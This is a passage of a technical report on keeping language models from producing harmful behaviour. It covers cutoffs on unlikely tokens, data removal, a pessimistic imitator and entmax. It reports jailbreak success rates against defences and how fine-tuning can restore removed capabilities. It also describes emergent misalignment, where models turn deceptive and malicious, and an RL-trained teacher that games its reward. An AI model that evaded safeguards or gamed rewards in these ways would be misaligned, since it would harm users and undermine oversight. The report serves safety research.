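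A developer could also apply the cutoff to the prompt and reject any prompt that contains a token the cutoff would remove. This would reject most ordinary prompts, because a cutoff of 0.0003 removes about 4% of the tokens that people write. The check wouldn't stop a prompt that builds up evidence using only common tokens.

### How far the theorem applies to real models

The second assumption is stronger than it looks because it requires the ill-behaved part to behave badly after *every* prompt, and even a dishonest writer produces some harmless text. But the proof uses this assumption only for the prompt that it finds, so a weaker version covering such prompts would probably be enough.

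A more serious objection is that the theorem assumes each new sentence from $P_-$ adds at least $\beta$ of evidence on average, however long the text already is. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence in real models accumulates more slowly than that. If it grew with the square root of the number of sentences in the example above, the harmful token would pass the cutoff after six sentences instead of three. Wolf and colleagues also extend the theorem to cases where the evidence per sentence declines as a power law. The cutoff would hold against arbitrarily long prompts only if the total evidence had a ceiling, and slowing growth alone doesn't imply one.

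The theorem also shows only that a prompt exists, and an attacker can't observe the ill-behaved part, $P_-$, directly. Wolf and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice with Llama 2 13B chat, using a separately trained model in place of $P_-$. They estimated that misbehaviour should take over after about three sentences, and measured a similar length. A default prompt asking for good behaviour delayed it by about one sentence.

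These tests covered personality traits and opinions, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration, in a model from 2023. They don't show that a prompt of similar length would bring out a rare skill, especially one absent from the training data. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence. Extending it to a complete fraudulent email would require scoring the whole output, which would change both $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

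Safety training might make the ill-behaved part easier to single out. Wolf and colleagues estimated a $\beta$ about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the same model before training. They conjecture that safety training lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$, which would partly cancel the benefit.

The theorem covers a model with fixed weights, without any separate system that checks prompts or outputs. Chen and colleagues tested some defences of this kind alongside PreSafe, their own method, which trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter R1 model failed to refuse a harmful request:

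| Type of prompt | No defence | Filter for improbable prompts | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text optimised by an algorithm | 48.5% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.6% | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| StrongReject | 66.0% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 64.4% | 65.2% | 18.8% |

The filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, which resembles applying a cutoff to the prompt. It stopped many of the algorithm's prompts, which tend to look like gibberish, but almost none of the fluent ones. PreSafe worked much better, though it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.0% to 11.4%. Its failure rate was more than three times as high on WildJailbreak as on StrongReject, so testing only with plainly worded requests would have made it look considerably safer.

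The prompts behind the 0.0% result came from a standard collection of attacks developed on other models. An attacker who could adapt them to the PreSafe model might succeed more often, so even the 0.0% isn't evidence of an exclusion.

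## Testing the exclusion after fine-tuning, and comparing it with removing the data

Unlike changing the sampler or the prompt, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen texts) changes the model's weights, and therefore the probabilities that a cutoff acts on. If a developer finds that every known harmful token falls below the cutoff, that result holds only for the weights they tested.

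### Why a little training lifts a token over the cutoff

Truncation doesn't change the weights, so the model still gives a dropped token some positive probability $p$. (Anyone who has the weights can simply switch the cutoff off, so fine-tuning matters most when a provider runs the sampler but lets customers train their own version of the model.)

Raising a token's score by $\Delta$ relative to all the others multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\Delta}$. To reach a cutoff of $\tau$, the score has to rise by

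$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.0001$ and $\tau=0.0003$, this is about 1.1 nats, which triples the odds.

Fine-tuning on an example that contains the token raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, while an example without it lowers the score only in proportion to $p$. If each step changes the score by exactly $1-p$ or $p$, as in the first section's rough estimate, the token's probability takes about 6,700 steps in the same context to fall from 0.0003 to 0.0001, and two appearances are enough to reverse that drop.

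| Token's probability before fine-tuning | Score increase needed to pass 0.0003 | Appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1 in a billion | 12.6 | 13 |

Real training takes much smaller steps, so the true counts are higher, but the imbalance between the two pushes remains. Networks also share parameters between contexts, so training on an example can make the same token more likely in similar contexts that the fine-tuning data doesn't include.

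The model can produce a text only if every token in it passes the cutoff. If 49 of the 50 tokens in a fraudulent message already pass and the remaining one has a probability of 0.0001, raising that token's score by 1.1 nats makes the whole message possible. A customer who fine-tunes the model on harmless business letters could cause a change that small by accident.

### Training a second model on truncated outputs

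A developer might try to train a second model to produce the zeros itself, using the first model's truncated outputs as training data. None of those outputs contains a dropped token, but the second model also ends in a softmax, so it gives every token a positive probability.

Training on the truncated probabilities themselves doesn't help either. Let $p_j$ be the second model's probability for token $j$, and $q_j$ the first model's probability after truncation. The gradient on the second model's score for that token is $p_j-q_j$. For a dropped token, $q_j$ is zero, so the gradient is $p_j$, which again shrinks as the token's probability falls.

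The second model is therefore in about the same position as a model trained on data with the text removed, and it needs its own cutoff. The behaviour could still be harder to restore by fine-tuning in this model than in the first, which learned it but doesn't show it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a related result by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which a model trained from scratch to match one that had "unlearned" some material could perform like a model that had only ever seen harmless data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that those experiments went no further than 500 million parameters and 500 steps of fine-tuning.

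Neither result involved truncation. If the first model were sampled with truncation, the second model would still be trained on whatever the cutoff keeps, and generalised behaviour would be included as ordinary training examples.

### Removing the documents

O'Brien and colleagues removed training data on biology that bears on weapons. They measured the model's knowledge of this subject with a public set of multiple-choice questions designed to be harmless in themselves. To build the filter, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. They treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect, which covered 8.4% of the main training set. The strict version of the filter deleted all suspect documents. A milder version did the same in the main training set, but in the last stage of training it used a small classifier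 to review the suspect documents and restore some.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. Three other models could pick the right answer to 32% of the test questions without seeing the question, so the last column leaves those questions out.

| Model | All questions | Questions that are harder to guess |
|---|---|---|
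| No filter | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Mild filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. General knowledge didn't suffer noticeably.

To test how well this lasts, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the papers that had supplied the terms, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They mainly compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles the network's internal activations on harmful text. Before any attack, the two were about equally effective. Under fine-tuning, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as existing safeguards applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

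O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. An attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly 0.2% of the processor hours used to train the model. They think good data may be harder to get, because the question set and papers reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. Data on fraud would be much easier to get, since anyone with an email account receives examples.

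Removing the data also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions from paper abstracts and asked each one with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking mostly prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included the abstract. Truncation wouldn't have helped, because the answer's tokens become likely when the prompt contains the answer.

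Researchers also dispute what the fine-tuning results mean. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the released models' weights in a form that produces the same outputs but responds differently to training. The filtered model then learned the removed material about as fast as the unfiltered one. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn the material more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the data.

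These attacks lasted only 293 steps, with three runs each, so they don't directly test the claim about 10,000 steps. On questions held back from fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model still scored 54% against 60% for the unfiltered model, a difference too small to confirm with three runs. Rosati and colleagues make a stronger argument in theory, with a toy model whose weights contain no information about the removed data but which learns the behaviour in a single step because it already has the features it needs. They accept that filtering can be useful, but removing all the information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

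### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents removes harmless text and misses unwanted fragments in other documents. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2's training documents were in English, yet the model learned some French from short quotations in them. Text from a removed demonstrator could remain in the same way, for instance when a newspaper quotes a fraudster's letters.

They therefore trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. In one version, the model reads the marked tokens but is not trained to predict them. The stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder so the model cannot read them. They tested the method on medicine, and biology was the closest subject they wanted to preserve. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

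For the largest model, the stricter version made training over 7,000 times less compute-efficient on medical text, meaning an unfiltered model could predict such text equally well with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient. Both losses in efficiency grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, with little loss in other subjects.

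When given a medical question, these models still often used the right medical words, but in false or repetitive sentences. Their probabilities for the correct continuations had fallen substantially, but the tokens could still be sampled.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for these errors, but it also removes more harmless text.

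In fine-tuning tests on the 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, and undoing document removal took 1.5 times as much. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representation of unwanted text towards a random direction. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made the same measurement on models with about a billion parameters and included its own method. The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything.

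| Method | Tokens of fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Removing tokens | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, with active suppression | 2,090,000 |

Here token removal is only about 1.5 times as durable as RMU. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained without the medical documents.

Their own method keeps some of the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step on that text with the sign of the gradient reversed, to make the model worse at predicting it. The score of each token in the text then falls in proportion to $1-p$. Unlike the decrease from ordinary training, this one doesn't shrink as the token becomes less likely. The token's probability still can't reach zero, but it can fall much further below a cutoff.

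A developer could use the removed demonstrators' text in this way. But most of a fraudster's words are ordinary English, and suppressing them could damage the model's ordinary English too. Glarou and Jaggi found limited side effects for medicine, but medicine has its own vocabulary.

All four amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The two experiments used different models and measured different things. A model can learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical prose well before it can answer hard questions. The more pessimistic figure is more relevant to a cutoff, because a cutoff acts on token probabilities, which this loss measures.

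### Knowledge and conduct

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering training data to prevent a model from learning precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not *propensities* such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A protocol is hard to guess without having read it, whereas a model can learn to be rude or dishonest from almost any novel. They suggest that this difference explains why filtering worked for them but had failed in earlier work on toxic text.

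O'Brien and colleagues tested the second half of this on two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to get it to comply by putting a series of examples in the prompt. They warn that larger models may not behave the same way.

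Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation. After filtering, a model can distinguish medical text from other text because medical text consists of tokens the model rarely saw, whereas toxic text consists of words it saw often in other contexts. They still expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's character, but they didn't test this.

Whether removing demonstrators works depends on what the remaining text contains. If one of them wrote the only description of how to disable a particular safety system, removal works as it does for biology. But if they wrote fraudulent emails, a model can still learn to write such emails by combining or generalising from the polite business letters, crime novels and scam warnings that remain.

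In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether removing data changes a model's conduct. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about AI systems, much of which describes AIs that deceive people or seize power. The models chose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios. Removing this text reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another.

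Removing the data reduced the behaviour, but much of it survived. The filter removed text about AI but left in text about people who lie or cling to power, which the model could have drawn on. No reasonable truncation cutoff would have removed the remaining behaviour, because the model gave the bad option the higher probability.

Adding examples worked better than removing them. When about 1% of the training text was invented stories and articles in which AIs behave well, bad choices on the first set fell to 9%, even with the original text still included. This suggests that after removing demonstrators, it may help to add text showing what the remaining ones do in the contexts where the removed ones misbehaved. That would make the bad tokens less likely relative to the good ones, so a cutoff could separate them more easily.

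### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also bring out behavior that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws that the prompts hadn't asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code, an effect usually called *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the prompts presented it as teaching material.

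*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Those rates are still far above what a token cutoff could be expected to catch. The misalignment also isn't limited to one model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), every model that Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues trained on the same narrow dataset became misaligned.

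One explanation is that the model learned a bad character in its original training and that fine-tuning makes this character more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives causal evidence for this. Blocking a few directions that existed in the network's activations before fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models.

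This account would be a problem for approaches that rely on removing demonstrators. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in the training data. An honest novelist can write such quotes, so removing everyone who committed fraud would still leave fictional villains in the data. Fine-tuning could then lead the model to answer users as one of those villains.

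The explanation isn't settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two other explanations, one based on the intent that the data implies and one on the training process, and leaves the question open. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) casts doubt on whether the existing explanations generalise, because they depend heavily on particular datasets.

Whatever the cause, the effect fits the earlier example of a mixture of demonstrators, in which a cutoff of 0.0003 stopped working once one demonstrator's weight rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, an increase of 0.4 nats in log-odds. A prompt can raise that weight for one conversation, while fine-tuning can raise it for all of them.

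*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which later training on harmless data hid a model's misalignment from general tests, but prompts resembling the original fine-tuning data still brought it out. A developer who didn't choose the fine-tuning data should therefore ask to see it and base some of the test prompts on it. The model's activations before fine-tuning may help in choosing the other prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the activations for each test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to that question would be afterwards.

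### What truncation adds to a filtered model

Removing demonstrators' text from the training data makes a harmful token less likely, and truncation sets small probabilities to zero. For example, removal might lower a token's probability in some context from 0.0001 to 0.000001.

| Training text | Appearances in a billion draws, no truncation | Appearances with a cutoff of 0.0003 | Score increase before it passes the cutoff |
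|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 100,000 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Removed | 1,000 | 0 | 5.7 |

With truncation, both versions look equally safe until someone fine-tunes them or writes a prompt that favours the token. The filtered model is then safer because its margin below the cutoff is about five times as large. Without truncation, the filtered model still produces the token a thousand times in a billion draws. Combining truncation with data removal makes most sense on a hosted service, where the provider keeps the cutoff in place and the removal makes it harder for customers to raise the token above it by fine-tuning.

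To measure the margin, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the model on text similar to the removed demonstrators' writing, stopping at regular intervals to check the token probabilities in other passages by those demonstrators. The margin is the number of steps before every token in at least one passage is above the cutoff. This number depends on the learning rate, so the developer should try several rates and report the one that breaks the exclusion in the fewest steps, as Rathi and Radford did in their fine-tuning tests. A second copy, fine-tuned on harmless text, would show whether ordinary fine-tuning can also break the exclusion.

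The public models from *Deep Ignorance* would suit a first trial because they come in filtered and unfiltered versions with the same design. O'Brien and colleagues scored most answers by comparing probabilities rather than by sampling text, so their results don't show what a cutoff would contribute.

Filtering the training data also lowers the probability that a model gives to legitimate language resembling the removed text. In the billion-parameter models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, removing medical documents made the correct answers to biology questions less likely, and active suppression made them less likely still. Truncating a filtered model's output at the same cutoff will then drop more of the words that a biologist would use. The exclusion rate therefore needs measuring again after filtering, on text from the remaining demonstrators whose subjects are closest to the removed ones.

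## Alternatives that ask for help or are trained to give exact zeros

A truncated model picks a next token even in contexts where its training data show little about what the remaining demonstrators would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that can ask the demonstrator instead. Other researchers have trained models with functions that can give exact zeros in place of softmax, so the zeros don't depend on a cutoff added afterwards.

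### The pessimistic imitator

The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis gives every action a probability in every situation, and each has a weight that measures how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It chooses its next action as follows:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of itself and those above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number.
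2. It gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the demonstrator is a clerk who can pay an invoice, return it or falsify it. The imitator keeps both hypotheses, A and B.

| | Pay | Return | Falsify | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
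| Hypothesis A (weight 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B (weight 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | – |
| The same, with a cutoff of 0.05 | 0.694 | 0.306 | 0 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the hypotheses by weight. Truncation then removes the 0.02 for "falsify" and rescales the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1. The pessimistic imitator doesn't rescale, so it leaves the decision to the clerk one time in five.

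Both methods exclude falsifying here, but truncation does so only because B has a low weight. If the two weights were equal, the ordinary imitator would falsify with probability 0.1, and the cutoff would keep that action. The pessimistic imitator would still exclude it because A gives it zero probability. Like the basis-aware test, the pessimistic imitator allows an action only if every explanation still under consideration allows it. It could therefore exclude generalised behaviour, which truncation usually can't, as long as one kept hypothesis gives that behaviour zero probability.

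The imitator loses that protection if it discards the correct hypothesis. Suppose misleading early evidence gives B a weight of 0.99 and A a weight of 0.01. With $\alpha=0.05$, the imitator drops A and falsifies one invoice in five, but with $\alpha=0.005$ it keeps A and never falsifies one.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of any event that can happen within a fixed number of steps while the imitator acts. The bound depends on how probable the event would have been if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and it approaches zero as that probability does, though much more slowly. The result needs no separate training phase and no chance to start again after a mistake, so it suits situations that can't be reset, such as a sales representative's dealings with a client.

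The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the true demonstrator exactly, and it applies only to runs in which the imitator never drops that hypothesis. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the chance of ever dropping it is at most $\alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ should be far below $w$. The demonstrator and the outside world must also respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

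For behaviour that the demonstrator would *never* show, the reasoning is short. Write $\pi(a)$ for the demonstrator's probability of taking action $a$, and $\theta$ for the probability that the imitator asks. While the true hypothesis is among those kept, the lowest probability can't exceed $\pi(a)$. Adding the cases in which the demonstrator chooses $a$ on request, the total probability is at most

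$$\pi(a)+\theta\,\pi(a)=(1+\theta)\,\pi(a).$$

The total is zero when $\pi(a)$ is zero, but when $\pi(a)$ is small but positive, the excess can build up over time. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, an event that takes 500 steps could be up to $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times as likely as under the demonstrator. The theorem shows that requests become rarer, which limits this growth over long runs.

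The guaranteed cutoff of Finlayson and colleagues requires the model to be accurate on every token, whereas the pessimistic imitator can be very uncertain as long as its list of models includes the true one. But Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this assumption is often unrealistic, since no computer model will match a real person exactly. They also give no general advice for estimating $w$, which is needed to set $\alpha$.

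They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't follow their preferences. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of one in $10^{14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run (1.5% of steps), and no client quit.

The proven limit on requests is far looser. It caps the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, and with the numbers from this example the cap is about $2\times10^{50}$. Each cube is at most one, so a run of any realistic length would stay under the cap even with a request at every step. The simulation is better evidence that requests can become rare, but it was set up with the true demonstrator on the list.

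### Staying close to an ordinary imitator

Developers often train a language model further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so they penalise the model for moving away from the original imitator. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, here the average of $\ln(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{imitator}})$ over the new model's own outputs. It is infinite if the new model ever does something to which the imitator gives zero probability. If the imitator instead leaves a plan with a probability of one in a million, reinforcement learning can make the new model follow that plan every time, with a total KL divergence of $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats.

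Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator allows this. Their proof uses the twin hypotheses described earlier, but here the twins switch to pursuing the reward almost perfectly after an unprecedented event. A short program can describe that switch, because it only has to define the event and the reward and search for actions that score well. If describing the switch again takes 20 bits, an optimiser can copy the twins from the event onwards with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $20\ln2$, or about 13.9 nats, even if no demonstrator would ever act that way.

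More training data barely helps. As the data grow, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes more bits to describe, so the switch requires a larger divergence. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse still. Even with a perfect copy of the demonstrators, a limit of 0.01 would let an optimiser do something forbidden nearly one time in a hundred.

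To see whether real models behave similarly, they trained a "teacher" to chat with a "student". The language model Mixtral was both the student and the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. The teacher earned a reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive, and an empty reply earned half the maximum. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

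With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student then did the same. Most of the 20 nats were used in the first few replies, because Mixtral soon predicted that the empty replies would continue. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

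A budget of 10 nats allows a model to always use a behaviour that the imitator shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They didn't measure this, but their judgement about the data is reasonable. The experiment doesn't test their claim that the best way to earn a reward is usually simple, and the silence it produced is far from catastrophic.

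Truncating the imitator would only partly fix this. A cutoff of 0.0003 removes every token with a surprisal above about 8.1 nats. But an optimiser could still reach the unwanted pattern through several tokens that are each likely enough to pass the cutoff, and once the pattern was established, the imitator would give its tokens probabilities well above the cutoff.

Replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one fixes the theoretical problem. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the demonstrator's. The KL penalty divides by the imitator's probabilities, so lower ones can only increase it. Any model within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and the penalty is infinite if the model gives any probability to an action the demonstrator would never take.

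The repair makes the choice of demonstrators more important. If the trusted demonstrators commit fraud once in a million opportunities, a 14-nat budget still lets an optimiser commit fraud every time. The optimiser can make any behaviour likely unless its true probability is zero or far too low for the budget to raise that much.

### The costs of asking

The imitator may never stop asking for help. If its chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of the cubes of these chances would be finite, as the theorem requires, but it would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely. Requests are especially awkward for a language model because it takes a step for every token. If it asked at 1% of tokens, only 0.7% of 500-token outputs would finish without a request. Many of the people who wrote the training text would also be unavailable to answer.

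If the kept hypotheses disagree completely, the lowest probability they assign to each action is zero. An optimiser that has to stay close to this imitator then has no usable policy, because every action carries an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues would let the optimiser decline to act and, ideally, ask a person for help.

Nobody can run the full method on a language model, because it would have to track an enormous number of hypotheses about how people write. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it, but they suggest that using several trained models in place of the hypotheses might be a step in the right direction. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

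Ordinary trained models also can't output exact zeros, because each ends in a softmax. Suppose four models assign a harmful token the probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.004 and 0.0001. Their average, 0.031, is above a cutoff of 0.0003, but the lowest is below it. Taking the minimum and then truncating might catch some generalised behaviour that truncating a single model would miss. This would fail if all four models generalised the same way, which is quite likely if they learned from similar text.

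*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a related rule to whole outputs. The strictest version gives each output the lowest probability that any of several models gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. The general version makes up to $R$ attempts. For any set of unsafe outputs, its risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

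Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with two ordinary image sources and a third that hid a credit card number in every picture. With $s=2$, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt and on none with four. They call the test a sanity check and expect much more abstention for long texts, since the overlap between two language models can shrink exponentially with length. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also argues that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the protection.

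### Sparsemax and entmax

Another way to get zeros is to replace softmax. *Sparsemax*, which Martins and Astudillo introduced, returns the probability distribution closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. It subtracts the same number $b$ from every score and replaces any negative result with zero, choosing $b$ so that the results sum to one.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, generalised this to a family called *entmax*. For a chosen number $\alpha$ above 1 (unrelated to the pessimistic imitator's), the probabilities are

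$$p_i=\max\big((\alpha-1)s_i-b,\ 0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Setting $\alpha=2$ gives sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the result approaches softmax. Here are the probabilities for the three scores used in the first section:

| Function | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Entmax, $\alpha=1.2$ | 0.762 | 0.233 | 0.005 |
| Entmax, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0 |
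| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For $\alpha=1.5$, the formula halves each score, subtracts $b\approx0.589$ and squares the result. The first two tokens get $(1.5-0.589)^2\approx0.83$ and $(1-0.589)^2\approx0.17$. The third token's value is negative before squaring, so it gets zero. A token always gets zero if its score is at least $1/(\alpha-1)$ below the highest. That gap is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for $\alpha=1.5$ and 5 for $\alpha=1.2$.

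The usual training loss doesn't work with these functions, because it is infinite whenever the token that came next has zero probability. Sparsemax and entmax have their own losses, which stay finite. If the third token came next in the example, the sparsemax loss would be 3. The gradient has the same form as for softmax, but the probability of a token that didn't come next can now reach exactly zero. When it does, the loss stops pushing that token's score down.

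### Results on generated text

Peters and colleagues first used entmax for translation and for predicting word endings. With $\alpha=1.5$, their German-to-English model kept an average of 16 of its 17,993 tokens at each step. Entmax with this setting also scored higher than softmax and sparsemax in all six translation directions they tested. When predicting word endings, the best model trained on plenty of data put all its probability on a single output in 81% of cases. In those cases, the complete list of possible outputs is easy to find, whereas a truncated language model usually has too many possible outputs to list.

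One of their examples also shows that a model trained to give exact zeros can still favour a wrong answer. When asked for the past participle of "draw", the model gave nonzero probability to only three outputs. It gave 32% to "drawn" and 66% to "drawed", a form it had wrongly generalised from regular verbs.

Exact zeros can also correct a fault in translation models, which often give an empty translation a higher probability than any real one. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, report that entmax effectively solves this problem. They also improved their models by adding label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token a little probability. This works against exact zeros, so the model that translates best may not be the one that gives zero probability to the most tokens.

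For open-ended writing, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model with the entmax loss. Judges rated its continuations of 100 stories on a five-point scale:

| Method | Fluency | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Top-p | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Entmax | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The entmax model also used more varied vocabulary, with 14,702 different words across 1,000 stories. Top-p used 12,008 and the human originals 15,377.

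These are good results for a small, old model, but they measure quality and variety, not how much the model excludes. On Wikipedia text, the entmax model with $\alpha=1.2$ ruled out fewer tokens than ordinary truncation with top-p at 0.95, keeping 2,532 tokens per step on average against 562. A larger $\alpha$ would probably rule out more, but Martins and colleagues chose theirs for prediction quality.

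A developer also can't simply add entmax to a finished model. Martins and colleagues measured prediction error with a version of perplexity that tolerates zeros, where lower is better. Entmax scored 13.2 on a model trained with the entmax loss but 20.7 on one trained in the usual way. Entmax can also be slower than softmax. Peters and colleagues processed 13,000 words per second in training with $\alpha=1.5$, compared with 14,500 for softmax. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) describes such functions as significantly slower when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

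### Whether trained zeros last longer

The zeros from entmax can disappear, like those from truncation. The function recalculates $b$ from the scores in every context, so a prompt that raises a harmful token's score far enough makes its probability positive again. Training produced the zeros only in contexts like those in the data, so nothing ensures that the harmful token's score is low in a context that no remaining demonstrator would have written.

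Anyone who has the weights can also replace entmax with softmax on the same scores, which gives every token a nonzero probability. The text might get worse, since the model was trained with entmax.

Fine-tuning can restore a token just as quickly. When a token with zero probability appears in the new text, its score gets the full upward push, because $1-p_j$ equals one. For example, if one training step changed each of the three scores above by exactly its gradient, with $\alpha=1.5$, and the third token came next once, the scores would become about 2.17, 1.83 and 1. The third token's probability would rise from zero to 0.036. Real steps are much smaller, but the push is as strong as for a very unlikely token under softmax.

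Entmax training may leave an excluded token's score just below the level at which the token becomes possible again, because the loss stops pushing the score down once the token's probability reaches zero. A small change that fine-tuning makes for other reasons could then bring the token back. Martins and colleagues didn't test this, so the comparison rests on the formulas. A direct test would fine-tune an entmax model and a truncated softmax model on the same text and count the steps until each could produce a token it had excluded.
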